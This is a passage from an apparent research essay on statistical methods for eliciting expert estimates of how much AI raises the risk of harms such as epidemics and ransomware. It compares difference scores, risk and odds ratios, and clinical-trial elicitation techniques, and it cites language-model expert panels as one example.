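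Later defenders of difference scores disputed the assumptions behind the standard formula. In *The reliability of difference scores when errors are correlated* (1977), Williams and Zimmerman pointed out that independent errors don't follow from the rest of the theory, and they derived formulas that don't assume them. Their *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* (1996) examined the other assumption, that the two sets of scores vary equally. Textbooks often assumed this for convenience, but it tends to make difference scores look least reliable. In one example, the first test has a reliability of 0.5 and the second has 0.9. If the first set of scores has a tenth of the standard deviation of the second, the difference has a reliability of 0.89.

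*Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* (2026) still calls the logic of difference scores indefensible, although it concedes that the scores can be reliable when the true changes vary enough compared with the errors.

That condition may hold for AI uplift when attackers start from similarly low chances of success and AI helps with some attacks far more than others. Suppose p0 is between 1% and 3% in every scenario, while p1 ranges from 2% to 60%. The baselines then hardly affect the ranking, and the estimated uplifts are about as reliable as the estimates of p1. If p0 instead ranged from 5% to 60% and AI added between 2 and 6 percentage points in each case, errors of a few percentage points in either estimate could easily put the scenarios in the wrong order.

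## Which errors in expert estimates cancel, and which remain?

The variance formula depends on the size of the errors in p0 and p1 and the correlation between them. Studies of AI uplift rarely measure either. The best evidence on the size of forecasting errors comes from geopolitics, where forecasters eventually find out whether they were right.

### How noisy forecasts are

In *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues analyzed a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people estimated the probability of events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The organizers randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, and with or without training in probability. Each year the most accurate 2% joined teams of superforecasters.

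The analysis separates three influences on accuracy. Bias is a consistent tendency to answer too high or too low. Information is the variation in forecasts that follows what happens, and noise is the rest of the variation. Suppose people have to estimate the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. Someone who has seen the first toss answers 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and this variation is information. Someone who has mistakenly watched an unrelated coin gives the same two answers, but that variation is noise. Over many trials, both people's answers average 25%, the correct probability of two heads, so the average doesn't reveal the mistake.

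Removing all noise from ordinary forecasters' estimates a month before the outcome would have cut their Brier score, a measure of squared error, by roughly 50%. Removing bias would have cut it by about 25%, and complete information would have removed the rest. On the same 140 questions, superforecasters had about a quarter as much noise as untrained people working alone. The organizers designed their training to correct biases, but it improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise.

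Noise also raised the average forecast. The events were changes from the status quo, and they happened about 19% of the time. The model's estimates for untrained individuals imply an average forecast of about 38%. Without bias, their noise alone would have raised the average to about 26%, because a forecast that starts low has more room to rise than to fall.

The forecasters Satopää and colleagues studied got regular feedback and predicted events that happened about one time in five, whereas experts on epidemics get almost no feedback and must predict much rarer events. Satopää and colleagues also needed many questions with known answers to separate noise from bias, and they say that separating the two is arguably impossible for a single event.

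Their estimate of noise doesn't show how much one person's answer would change if someone asked again a month later. This matters a great deal for uplift, because stable differences between people affect both of a person's answers equally and cancel in the subtraction, while variation from one answer to the next does not. Suppose experts' estimates of each probability have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, with 8 points from stable differences and 6 from variation between answers (√(8² + 6²) = 10). The gap then has a standard deviation of 8.5 points. If stable differences contribute 6 points and variation between answers contributes 8, the gap's standard deviation is 11.3 points, even though the spread of each probability is the same. Organizers could tell the two cases apart by repeating a few questions later, although experts may remember their answers.

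### Errors that affect both answers

How much of a shared error cancels depends on the error's form and on the measure of uplift. In this table, 0.3% and 1.5% are the assumed true probabilities, and the errors are invented.

| Error | p0 | p1 | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.2 points | 5 |
| 0.5 points added to both | 0.8% | 2.0% | 1.2 points | 2.5 |
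| Both tripled | 0.9% | 4.5% | 3.6 points | 5 |
| 0.5 points added to p1 only | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.7 points | 6.7 |

Subtraction removes an error that adds the same amount to both answers, and division removes one that multiplies both by the same factor. When both answers are tripled, subtraction reduces the error only slightly, from 3 percentage points in p1 to 2.4 in the difference.

When an expert misreads the outcome in the same way for both estimates, the error often multiplies both by the same number. For example, an expert who reads "100,000 deaths" as "100,000 infections" might give probabilities that are ten times too high both with and without AI. The ratio would still be right if AI raised the probability of these smaller outbreaks by the same factor as that of outbreaks that kill 100,000 people.

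In *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), language models standing in for experts misread a question. The study repeated earlier elicitations, including SaferAI's ransomware scenario, with panels of five imaginary experts, each panel played by one model. After the first round, a language model acting as mediator summarized the answers and the panelists revised them. One question asked for the average ransom, and the worksheet listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The human experts had estimated the size of a payment, as intended, but four of the five panelists in each panel started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, which is the average across all victims, including those who pay nothing.

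Lorenz and Fritz then clarified the question and asked again. The table divides the panels' median first-round answers by the two possible baselines.

| Panel and imagined AI | Original answer / $550,000 | Original answer / $165,000 | Clarified answer / $550,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, weakest AI | 0.33 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.1, strongest AI | 0.40 | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, weakest AI | 0.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
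| Claude Opus 4.1, strongest AI | 1.05 | 3.48 | 1.82 |

The GPT-5.1 panel's answers imply that AI cuts ransoms by more than half when compared with the worksheet's baseline. They imply a small increase, close to the result for the clarified question, when compared with the baseline most panelists had in mind. The error from misreading the question therefore mostly cancels if the same panelist supplies both numbers, but remains if the baseline comes from elsewhere. The error does not cancel for Opus 4.1 and the strongest AI, possibly because the average over all victims can also rise when more of them pay.

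Feedback made the error worse in the Opus 4.1 panel. Only one panelist had read the question correctly, and that panelist's estimate for the weakest AI was $575,000. After the mediator noted in a summary that one estimate was notably higher than the rest, the panelist lowered it to $275,000.

### Answer formats and small probabilities

The format of the answer can cause an enormous shared error. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for the risk of human extinction by 2100 and 2% for the risk of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, then filled in the X in "1 in X." The medians fell to 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million.

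The difference between the two medians shrank from 3 percentage points to about 0.000003 points, but the ratio only fell from 2.5 to 2. These two risks aren't a p0 and a p1. The examples also changed along with the format, so the survey can't show which change mattered more. Experts and superforecasters may also be less easily swayed. But if a format multiplies both answers by a similar factor, the ratio will be much more stable than the difference.

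People can also misread "1 in X" answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that they may take the larger denominator to mean the larger risk, and so rank 1 in 700 above 1 in 500. An expert comparing the two epidemic forecasts as 1 in 333 and 1 in 67 could make the same mistake. Writing them as 3 in 1,000 and 15 in 1,000 avoids it.

Marking both answers on one scale can also distort the uplift estimate. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a medical project in which specialists marked several conditional probabilities on a single line from 0 to 1 and appeared to space the marks for visual effect. On a line 10 centimeters long, 0.3% and 1.5% would be 1.2 millimeters apart. An expert who wanted two clearly separate marks would have to exaggerate the uplift.

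There is still some evidence that people can distinguish small probabilities. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes political scientist Jeffrey Friedman as saying that, in research he co-authored, forecasters gained the most accuracy from precise numbers when they described very small probabilities. His example is the difference between 5% and 2%, but many catastrophic risks are far less likely than that.

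### How noise can become a shared error

Random noise can produce an error that adds the same amount to both answers. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) propose that people estimate an event's probability by counting examples in memory, and that they sometimes misread a memory. They call this account "probability theory plus noise" because the reasoning is correct apart from the misreadings.

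Suppose a share p of someone's memories contains the event, and the person misreads each memory with probability d. The person correctly counts a share 1 − d of the examples and wrongly counts a share d of everything else. The average estimate is therefore

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

If an event's probability is 50%, mistaking examples of it for non-examples balances mistaking non-examples for examples. If the event is rare, there are many more non-examples to mistake for examples, so the average estimate is too high.

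With d = 0.1, the average estimate is 10.24% for a true probability of 0.3% and 11.2% for a true probability of 1.5%. The difference shrinks by only a fifth, from 1.2 to 0.96 points, because the d added to both estimates cancels, but the ratio falls from 5 to 1.09.

Costello and Watts tested whether the noise cancels in this way. They asked people for the probabilities of two events, of both happening, and of at least one happening. By the rules of probability, the first two numbers must add up to the same total as the last two. People's individual estimates were biased, but the two sums were very close on average, as the model predicts when each sum contains d twice.

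The model was fitted to everyday judgments, and Costello and Watts limit it to simple probabilities, not conditional ones. Expert forecasts of rare harms don't fit the same pattern. With d = 0.1, no average estimate could be below 10%, but the median expert in the epidemic survey answered 0.3%. Even a much smaller constant can distort a ratio, though. With d = 0.002, probabilities of 0.3% and 1.5% would become about 0.50% and 1.69%, so the difference would barely change while the ratio would fall from 5 to 3.4. Dividing two noisy estimates can therefore distort uplift more than subtracting them, even though the ratio holds up better when the error multiplies both estimates by the same factor.

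Both questions should divide the harm in the same way. Under the same model, if people estimate several routes to an epidemic separately and an analyst adds up the answers, each route contributes its own d. If the baseline question lists three routes and the with-AI question lists five, the two extra routes create a false uplift of 2d even if AI changes nothing. With d = 0.002, that is 0.4 percentage points.

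### Errors that affect only one answer

An expert who reads "AI matches top virologists at troubleshooting" as "AI can run a laboratory" makes an error that affects only p1, so it remains in both the difference and the ratio. Variation from one answer to the next also remains. In the Costello and Watts model, the variance of a single estimate is d(1 − d)/m, where m is the number of memories. With d = 0.1 and the 100 memories used in their simulations, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points. If the errors in the two answers are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, more than four times the average gap of 0.96 points. A person would then give a lower p1 than p0 about 41% of the time. Someone who answers both questions together would probably notice and correct the order, but the corrected gap could still be far from the right size.

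Asking about harm with AI may also lead people to give higher estimates, as the order of the tasks may have done in the malware pilot. Psychologists call this a demand effect, in which participants respond to what they think the researcher expects.

Attention could have a similar effect even if experts have no wish to please. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, notes that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible but overweight them once asked to think about them. If both questions make an epidemic equally easy to imagine, the two estimates share much of this error. If only the with-AI question vividly describes how an epidemic might start, more of the error ends up in p1, the with-AI estimate.

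Organizers could measure the pressure with a decoy. They would ask for p1 under several assumptions, one of which describes an impressive AI ability that has no bearing on the harm, such as translating poetry. Suppose forecasts rose from 0.3% to 0.7% for the poetry translator and to 1.5% for the virology troubleshooter. Up to 0.4 points of the 1.2-point increase might then come from the form of the question. This works only if the experts consider the decoy irrelevant, and some may take any impressive ability as a sign of general progress in AI.

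### One group or two?

Asking separate groups for p0 and p1 would hide the comparison from respondents, but their stable personal tendencies would no longer cancel. In the example with 8 points of stable variation and 6 points of variation between answers, separate groups would need about 5.6 times as many experts in total to estimate the average gap with the same precision.

There is little direct evidence on what pairing does to judgments of uplift. The closest comparison is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's "Linda problem," which Costello and Watts review. Participants read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and ranked statements about her by probability. She can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But when one group ranked the "bank teller" statement and another ranked the "feminist bank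 teller" statement, the second statement was ranked as more probable on average.

Tversky and Kahneman then showed both statements to the same people. In some versions, more than 80% still ranked the feminist bank teller higher. In later experiments that guarded against misunderstandings, the rate fell to between 10% and 50%. Asking how many women in a group of similar women fit each description also reduced it, to between 20% and 40%.

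Seeing both questions side by side therefore doesn't guarantee consistent answers. But the Linda problem is weak evidence about the size of uplift estimates, because Tversky and Kahneman designed it to mislead, and because ranking two statements is different from estimating the gap between two probabilities.

A proper test would randomly assign experts to give p0 only, p1 only, or both. If the experts who gave both reported a much larger average gap than the difference between the other two groups' averages, pairing the questions would be the likely cause. The test wouldn't show which gap was closer to the truth. Expert panels on AI risk are usually too small to divide into three groups.

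Language models make such experiments cheap. Lorenz and Fritz spent $1.69 repeating the malware pilot with GPT-5.1. They point out that an organizer can keep related questions in one conversation, which favors consistent answers, or start a new conversation for each, which favors independent ones. However, language models may not react to paired questions the way people do.

### Does agreement show that the errors are small?

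Experts who agree can still share an error, and the repeat of the malware pilot shows that agreement may prove little. Across the five tasks, the two human discussion groups differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the group with the higher estimates by only 5.0 points and Opus 4.1's by 12.8, so both were closer to that group than the other human group was.

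If GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5.0 points of one human group's on average, they must have been at least 11.6 points from the other's. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. All the panels also worked from the same 25% baseline and the same task descriptions, so they could easily have made the same mistakes.

Lorenz and Fritz treat the models' agreement with people as supporting evidence, not proof. They also ran a test with known answers, hiding one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and having the models predict it from the other agents' scores. On three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, and their predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Two of the benchmarks came out after both models' training cutoffs, so the models are unlikely to have recalled those scores from training.

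This is good evidence that the models can estimate a benchmark score from similar scores, but much weaker evidence that they can judge what criminals would do with an AI. On one benchmark, the largest deviation occurred when the hidden agent outperformed every agent shown to the panel. Forecasts about a new, more capable AI usually require the same kind of extrapolation.

A panel's internal agreement can be even more misleading. In the ransomware study, when one model played different imaginary experts, their estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round and by 0.5 points after the mediator's feedback. When different models played the same expert, their estimates differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. Someone who saw only one model's final answers would think the uncertainty was very small.

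Panels can agree on the reasons for an estimate and still give very different numbers. For the strongest imagined AI, the reasoning from both models' panels included limits on the growth of ransomware, such as law enforcement and a saturated market. From a baseline of 10 criminal groups making 200 attempts each, GPT-5.1's panel reached medians of 27 groups and 310 attempts, while Opus 4.1's reached 175 groups and 900 attempts. Multiplying the medians gives about 4 times the baseline number of attacks for GPT-5.1 and 79 times for Opus 4.1. The human experts' medians imply 6 times the baseline.

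## Is it better to ask for the ratio or the increase directly?

An organizer who has p0 can ask experts how much the AI changes it, then calculate p1 from their answers instead of asking for p1 directly. This should work well when experts know more about what an AI can do for attackers than about how often attacks succeed without it.

### Four questions to ask in place of p1

An expert could give the risk ratio, the odds ratio, the number of additional harms per 1,000 cases, or the share of harms in a world with the AI that would not have happened without it. This table shows the answers that match the epidemic survey, where p0 was 0.3% and p1 was 1.5%.

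| Question | Answer | Conversion to p1 − p0 |
|---|---|---|
| How many times as likely is the harm with the AI? (R) | 5 | (R − 1) × p0 |
| How many times as high are the odds? (Q) | 5.06 | (Q − 1) × p0 × (1 − p0) / [1 + (Q − 1) × p0] |
| How many more harms are there per 1,000 cases? (n) | 12 | n / 1,000 |
| What share of the harms would not have happened without the AI? (s) | 80% | s × p1 |

What counts as a case depends on the harm. For one step of a cyberattack, a case can be a criminal group that attempts the step. For an epidemic, it has to be something like an imaginary year, and the expert says how many more of 1,000 such years would contain an epidemic. If the risk is closer to one in a million, 1,000 cases are too few for a sensible answer, and the organizer should ask about 10 million.

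The question about additional harms gives the risk difference without any other estimate. Converting either of the two ratios to a risk difference requires p0, while converting the share requires p1. The share therefore suits an organizer whose data come from a period when attackers were already using AI. In the epidemic example, a share of 80% and a p1 of 1.5% give a risk difference of 1.2 percentage points.

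The share is much less useful if the organizer knows only p0. Shares of 80%, 90% and 95% correspond to risk ratios of 5, 10 and 20. If an expert answers 90% instead of 80%, the risk difference rises from 1.2 to 1.35 points when p1 is fixed at 1.5%, but from 1.2 to 2.7 points when p0 is fixed at 0.3%.

### Harms that would not have happened otherwise

Researchers in causal inference call this share the probability of necessity. It is the probability that a harm would not have happened without the AI, given that the AI was available and the harm did happen. According to *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), it equals (p1 − p0) / p1 if exogeneity and monotonicity hold. Writers who attribute harms to causes rarely state either assumption.

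Exogeneity means, roughly, that the AI's availability is unrelated to the other causes of the harm. An expert who imagines the AI arriving with better laboratory equipment violates this assumption, because the equipment would cause some of the extra epidemics. Monotonicity means that the AI never prevents a harm that would have happened without it.

Monotonicity is doubtful here because defenders use AI too, and it may prevent some attacks. Suppose 1,000 imaginary years would contain 10 major cyberattacks without an AI and 15 with it. If the AI prevents none of the original 10, 5 of the 15 are new, a share of 33%. If it helps defenders stop 5 of the original 10, 10 of the 15 are new, a share of 67%. The net increase is 5 attacks in both cases, but multiplying the share by p1 gives 10 attacks per 1,000 years in the second.

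*Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) shows that, without monotonicity, 1 − 1/R is only a lower bound on the share, so the share can exceed 50% even when the risk ratio is below 2. An organizer who asks for the share must therefore also ask how many harms the AI would prevent, and subtract them.

Experts may also confuse this share with the share of attacks in which criminals use AI. Criminals could use AI in nearly every attack even if most of their successful attacks would have worked without it.

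### What a stated ratio gains when p0 is uncertain

Suppose that p0 has a median of 1% and a 90% range from 0.2% to 5%, and that the true risk ratio is 1.2. If p0 and p1 were estimated independently, each with that much error, the estimated difference would have the wrong sign about 45% of the time.

Now suppose an expert states the ratio directly as 1.2, with a 90% range from 0.96 to 1.5. If the expert's uncertainty is normally distributed on a log scale, this answer implies a 9% probability that the ratio is below 1.

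The baseline is as uncertain as before, but it now affects the size of the increase and not its sign. At a ratio of 1.2, the AI adds 0.04 percentage points if p0 is 0.2%, 0.2 points if p0 is 1%, and 1 point if p0 is 5%.

If a company would withhold a model that increased the probability of harm by 0.5 points, the AI reaches that limit only if p0 is above 2.5%, which has about a 17% chance in this example. The mean increase is also larger than the median increase of 0.2 points. Because p0 could be far above 1% but not far below it, its mean is about 1.6%, which makes the mean increase about 0.32 points.

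An expert who gives a range of 0.96 to 1.5 for the ratio is making a strong claim. Two separate probabilities would give an equally precise ratio only if their errors had a correlation of about 0.99. The expert is in effect saying that p0 could be wrong by a factor of five, but that p1 would then be wrong by almost exactly the same factor.

### How medical researchers elicit a treatment effect

Researchers planning clinical trials for rare diseases have a similar problem. They need to know how well a standard treatment works and how well a new one might work, but they have few patients to learn from. Some ask doctors for the success rate on the standard treatment and then for the effect of switching to the new one.

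In *Elicitation of expert prior opinion to design the BARJDM trial*, Papadopoulou, Martin and colleagues (2024) describe doing this for juvenile dermatomyositis, a rare disease that inflames children's muscles and skin. Their trial compares methotrexate, the standard drug, with baricitinib. Detecting a doubling in the odds of success would take 416 patients, and recruiting that many in the UK would take several decades. The researchers planned to enroll 30 and combine the results with expert opinion.

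Ten specialists met for two days in August 2023. They estimated the success rate on methotrexate and gave a second, higher rate that they were 75% sure it would not reach. They then gave the probability that the odds ratio for baricitinib would exceed 1, and the probability that it would exceed 2. The group settled on these answers:

| Quantity | Group's final answer |
|---|---|
| Most likely success rate on methotrexate | 23% |
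| Rate that methotrexate has a 75% chance of staying below | 33% |
| Probability that the odds ratio exceeds 1 | 90% |
| Probability that the odds ratio exceeds 2 | 70% |

The researchers derived a most likely success rate of 55% on baricitinib from these four numbers. They assumed that the logarithm of the odds ratio follows a normal distribution, so the two probabilities determine its center and spread. The median odds ratio is about 3.2, with a 90% range from about 0.7 to 15. If the methotrexate rate were exactly 23%, an odds ratio of 3.2 would give a baricitinib rate of 49%. The published 55% is the peak of a distribution that also allows for other methotrexate rates.

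Papadopoulou and colleagues avoided relying on direct estimates of both success rates because the two would not be independent. A doctor who learned that methotrexate worked better than expected would probably expect more from baricitinib too. The researchers could treat the methotrexate rate and the odds ratio as independent, so they could ask about each separately. They also asked for the baricitinib rate, but only to check that the rate derived from the other two answers matched what the doctors believed.

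On the second day, the doctors reviewed published results for baricitinib and similar drugs in 176 patients. They raised the probability of an odds ratio above 2 from 60% to 70%, and the derived success rate on baricitinib rose from 41% to 55%. Their estimate for methotrexate stayed the same. New evidence about an AI should likewise change the ratio but not p0.

### When experts know the effect better than the baseline

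An earlier trial shows the potential benefit of this approach much more clearly. Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2015), in *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion*, asked 15 specialists about two drugs for childhood polyarteritis nodosa, a rare disease of the blood vessels. The specialists thought the most likely remission rate on the standard drug was 70%, but their 90% range was 30% to 91%. They were much more confident that the newer drug would work about as well.

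The researchers expressed each opinion as the number of patients whose results would justify that much certainty. This was 5 patients for the opinion about the standard drug, and 39 patients on each drug for the opinion about how the two drugs compared.

In the dermatomyositis trial, the doctors knew the baseline better than the effect. Their 90% range for success on methotrexate ran from 11% to 45%, while the range for the odds ratio spanned a factor of about 20. No randomized trial had tested baricitinib for the disease, and asking for an odds ratio couldn't make up for that lack of evidence.

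Both situations can arise with AI. If a new model is only slightly better than its predecessor, experts may not know whether the annual risk is 0.2% or 5% but still be fairly sure that the new model barely changes it. Subtracting two independent estimates works worst in this case, so asking for the ratio helps most. If the model has an ability that no AI had before, experts may be at least as uncertain about its effect as the doctors were about baricitinib.

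The comparison with medicine has limits. Doctors see how their patients respond to drugs, but experts on epidemics get almost no such feedback, so a narrow range from them deserves less trust.

### Which quantity should stay fixed?

Elicitation guides offer a general rule for choosing between these questions. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) calls two quantities independent for an expert if news about one wouldn't change the expert's beliefs about the other. When the quantities of interest aren't independent, it recommends "elaboration", which means finding independent quantities and calculating the original ones from them.

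One of its examples is a forecast of how many long-term illnesses people over 85 in the UK will have in 2035. The organizers split the forecast into the rate of illness in 2012, the percentage change in that rate, and the future population size. Good data existed for the 2012 rate and the population size, so the experts had to estimate only the percentage change.

For AI uplift, whether it is better to ask for the ratio or the increase alongside p0 depends on how the AI would cause harm. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017) explains that statisticians at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline ask experts whether a drug's relative or absolute effect depends less on the success rate without the drug.

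Suppose an AI makes every would-be attacker 20% more likely to succeed. If there are five times as many attackers as the expert thought, both p0 and the increase will be about five times as high, but the ratio will still be 1.2. Suppose instead that the AI lets novices carry out an attack that only specialists could manage before. If the specialists are more dangerous than the expert thought, p0 will be higher and the ratio lower, but the increase will stay the same because it comes from the novices.

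| p0 | Increase if the ratio is always 1.2 | Ratio if the increase is always 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.04 points | 2.0 |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 1.2 |
| 5% | 1.0 point | 1.04 |

The choice also depends on what evidence is available. For one heart drug, the main evidence came from trials that reported hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events happen in two groups. Dallow and colleagues found that experts were comfortable estimating a hazard ratio. For another drug, the best evidence came from reports on how many patients responded to a competitor's product, so the experts estimated the response rate itself.

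### When neither the ratio nor the increase is stable

Sometimes neither measure is independent of p0, for example if an AI helps both novices and specialists. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a widely used set of procedures and software, has two methods for such cases. Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues (2021) describe both in *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest*.

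In the extension method, the experts first need a distribution for one quantity, which here would be p0. They then suppose that p0 equals its median and give a distribution for p1, followed by a median for p1 at each of several other values of p0. In an invented example, an expert answers 0.26% if p0 is 0.2%, 1.2% if it is 1%, and 5.3% if it is 5%. The ratio falls from 1.3 to 1.06 as p0 rises, while the increase grows from 0.06 to 0.3 points. A computer can then draw many values of p0 and, for each one, a value of p1 that fits these answers.

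Holzhauer and colleagues used the extension method to forecast trial results for an asthma drug. The experts' judgments agreed well with the results, although one success is weak evidence of how the method would perform elsewhere.

In the copula method, experts give separate distributions for p0 and p1, then estimate the probability that both quantities are above their medians or both are below. An answer of 50% means the two are unrelated. The table applies this method to the earlier example, with medians of 1% for p0 and 1.2% for p1 and the same relative uncertainty in each.

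| Chance that both are on the same side of their medians | Correlation | Probability that p1 is below p0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 45% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 38% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 28% |
| 95% | 0.99 | 12% |

This makes the method a poor choice for small uplifts. An expert who says 95% instead of 90% reduces the probability of a negative uplift by more than half, and probably no one could know which answer is right.

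A simpler option is to fix p0 at a single value. *The Role of Expert Judgment in Statistical Inference and Evidence-Based Decision-Making* describes how five experts did this for a trial of the drug pyrimethamine. Each expert gave a best estimate of the probability that a patient on placebo would die or develop the infection toxoplasmosis within two years. Assuming that estimate was correct, each then drew a distribution for the probability of the same outcome on the drug. The statisticians converted the drawings into hazard ratios, so the experts did not have to think about hazard ratios themselves.

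An organizer studying AI could similarly write, "Assume the annual risk without the AI is exactly 1%. What is it with the AI?" The malware pilot came close to this when it gave everyone a baseline of 25%. But if p0 might be 0.2% or 5%, the organizer still has to find out whether the ratio or the increase would stay the same at those values.

### Narrow ranges may be overconfident

The main objection to asking for a ratio is that a narrow range can still be inaccurate. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* reports that when people gave ranges they were 95% sure of, as few as 65% of the ranges contained the true value. Some of those studies may exaggerate the overconfidence, because researchers tend to choose questions with surprising answers.

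If the expert in the earlier example were that overconfident, the real uncertainty would be about twice as wide as stated. The 90% range for the ratio would be about 0.75 to 1.9 instead of 0.96 to 1.5, and the probability of a ratio below 1 would be 26% instead of 9%. That is still lower than the 45% for a ratio calculated from two independent estimates. The stated ratio would be that unreliable only if its range extended by a factor of nearly 10 in each direction.

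Even so, some experts may privately estimate p0 and p1 and divide one by the other to get the ratio. Their answer would contain the errors in both estimates, but the organizer would see only a single, confidently stated number. Asking for p1 as a check, as the dermatomyositis researchers did with baricitinib, can reveal some of these cases.

Feedback can help too. The polyarteritis specialists became less certain of their opinion about the two drugs when they saw how many patients' data it was equivalent to. For AI, an organizer could tell an expert that a range of 0.96 to 1.5 implies a correlation of 0.99 between the errors in p0 and p1, though a correlation is much harder to understand than a number of patients.

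### Asking for an increase suggests that there is one

Asking "How much does the AI increase the risk?" encourages an answer above zero. Dallow and colleagues saw a related problem in experts' estimates of drug effects. Experts who thought a drug might do nothing but couldn't do harm tended to shift their whole distribution upward to keep it from extending below zero.

They solve this by asking first how likely the drug is to have any benefit, and then how large the benefit would be if it had one. For one drug, the experts put the probability of any benefit at 80%. An expert might similarly say that an AI has a 40% chance of making no difference and a 60% chance of multiplying the risk by about 1.5, which gives an average ratio of about 1.3. An AI could also hinder attackers, or help defenders more than attackers, so the organizer should include a third option, that the risk goes down.

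The answer scale can also be neutral. Merrick, van Dorp and Singh's *Analysis of Correlated Expert Judgments from Extended Pairwise Comparisons* reports a study of collision risks for Washington State ferries. Experienced captains compared 60 pairs of situations that differed in one respect, such as whether the ship crossing the ferry's path was a navy vessel or a tanker. The scale ran from 9 on the left through 1 in the middle to 9 on the right, so captains could rate either situation as more dangerous. For AI, the drawback is that the scale stops at 9, so an expert who believes in a 50-fold increase can't report it.

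The threshold in a question can also influence the answers. In an experiment in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, about 180 people judged the probability that the number of Muslims in England and Wales exceeded 2 million, and the probability that it exceeded 8 million. On average, those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities for both. An organizer who asks whether an AI will multiply the risk by more than 10 may therefore get higher answers than one who asks whether it will multiply the risk by more than 2.

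### Where the arithmetic fails

The ratio is undefined if p0 is zero and nearly useless if p0 is close to zero. Suppose an expert thinks an AI would create a 0.1% risk of a harm that is practically impossible today. The ratio is 1,000 if "practically impossible" means one in a million, and a million if it means one in a billion. The increase is about 0.1 percentage points in both cases, so the organizer should ask for the increase or for p1.

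When harms are common, a risk ratio can produce an impossible probability. If p0 is 60%, a risk ratio of 2 would make p1 120%. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds from 1.5 to 3, which makes p1 75%. An odds ratio never gives a probability above 100%, so it is safer for the individual steps of a cyberattack, which can have high probabilities. Increases can also produce impossible probabilities, since adding 50 percentage points to 60% gives 110% and subtracting 0.5 points from 0.3% gives −0.2%.

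The disadvantage of odds ratios is that people may read them as risk ratios. If p0 is 25%, an odds ratio of 2 makes p1 40%, but someone who took it for a risk ratio would expect 50%. For rare harms such as epidemics, the two ratios are nearly equal, so there is little reason to use the less familiar odds ratio.

Relative figures can also make a tiny risk sound large to readers. They may mislead experts too, if an expert chooses a ratio because it sounds alarming enough. GlaxoSmithKline's software shows experts what their answers imply on other scales. With similar software, an expert who gives a ratio of 5 in the epidemic example could see that this means 12 more epidemics in 1,000 years, and lower the ratio if that seems too many.

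### How well do people judge ratios and differences?

People who run elicitations disagree about which format is easiest. Merrick and colleagues found that when accidents were very unlikely, experts were more comfortable comparing two situations than giving a probability for either one. The researchers still needed a probability for one situation to turn the ratios into actual risks. They suggest choosing a reference situation in which the event's probability is as close to 50% as possible, because people tend to overestimate probabilities near zero.

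Most doctors prefer differences to odds ratios, according to *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* (Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues, 2014), which gives the statistical details of the polyarteritis study. The researchers wanted an odds ratio, partly because a difference between two probabilities must lie between −1 and 1 and so may not fit a normal distribution. They asked the doctors how likely the newer drug was to have the higher remission rate, and how likely the standard drug was to be better by more than 10 percentage points. They then calculated the odds ratio from the answers.

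Papadopoulou and colleagues asked experts about odds ratios, and the experts needed practice before they could give realistic answers. It helped to point out that subtracting the second probability from the first gives the chance that the odds ratio is between 1 and 2. With answers of 90% and 70%, that chance is 20%.

*Bayesian Cohort and Cross-Sectional Analyses of the PINCER Trial* instead reports separate expert opinions about the groups with and without pharmacists' help. The trial tested whether pharmacists could reduce medication errors. Asking the experts for the relative effect would have meant asking about an odds ratio. Their opinions were similar to the trial data, so separate estimates can work well too.

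None of these studies randomly assigned experts to different formats, so they show which formats people liked or managed to answer, not which was most accurate. The ferry captains also judged very rare accidents, while the doctors judged outcomes that happen to a large share of patients. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* says there is "essentially no research" on which judgments about two quantities experts understand best or make most reliably.

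None of the AI studies described so far compares the formats either. The epidemic survey, the worm survey and the malware pilot all asked for probabilities, and their organizers calculated the uplift afterward. A proper comparison would randomly assign experts to give p1, the ratio or the number of additional harms, starting from the same p0. It would also need a question whose answer becomes known, such as how much an AI helps novices in a laboratory trial.

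## Can a risk model be built so that shared errors cancel?

An expert who states a ratio has to imagine the same baseline with and without the AI. With a risk model, the analyst can hold the baseline fixed by using one model for both worlds and changing only the parameters that the AI affects. An error in any other parameter then enters both p0 and p1.

### Drawing an uncertain number once

Suppose criminals attempt a certain attack N times a year. The analyst's median for N is 30, with a 90% range from 10 to 90. Each attempt has a 0.10% chance of success without AI and a 0.12% chance with it. (All these numbers are invented.) If N is the same in both worlds, the number of successful attacks that AI adds each year is

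N × 0.12% − N × 0.10% = N × 0.02%

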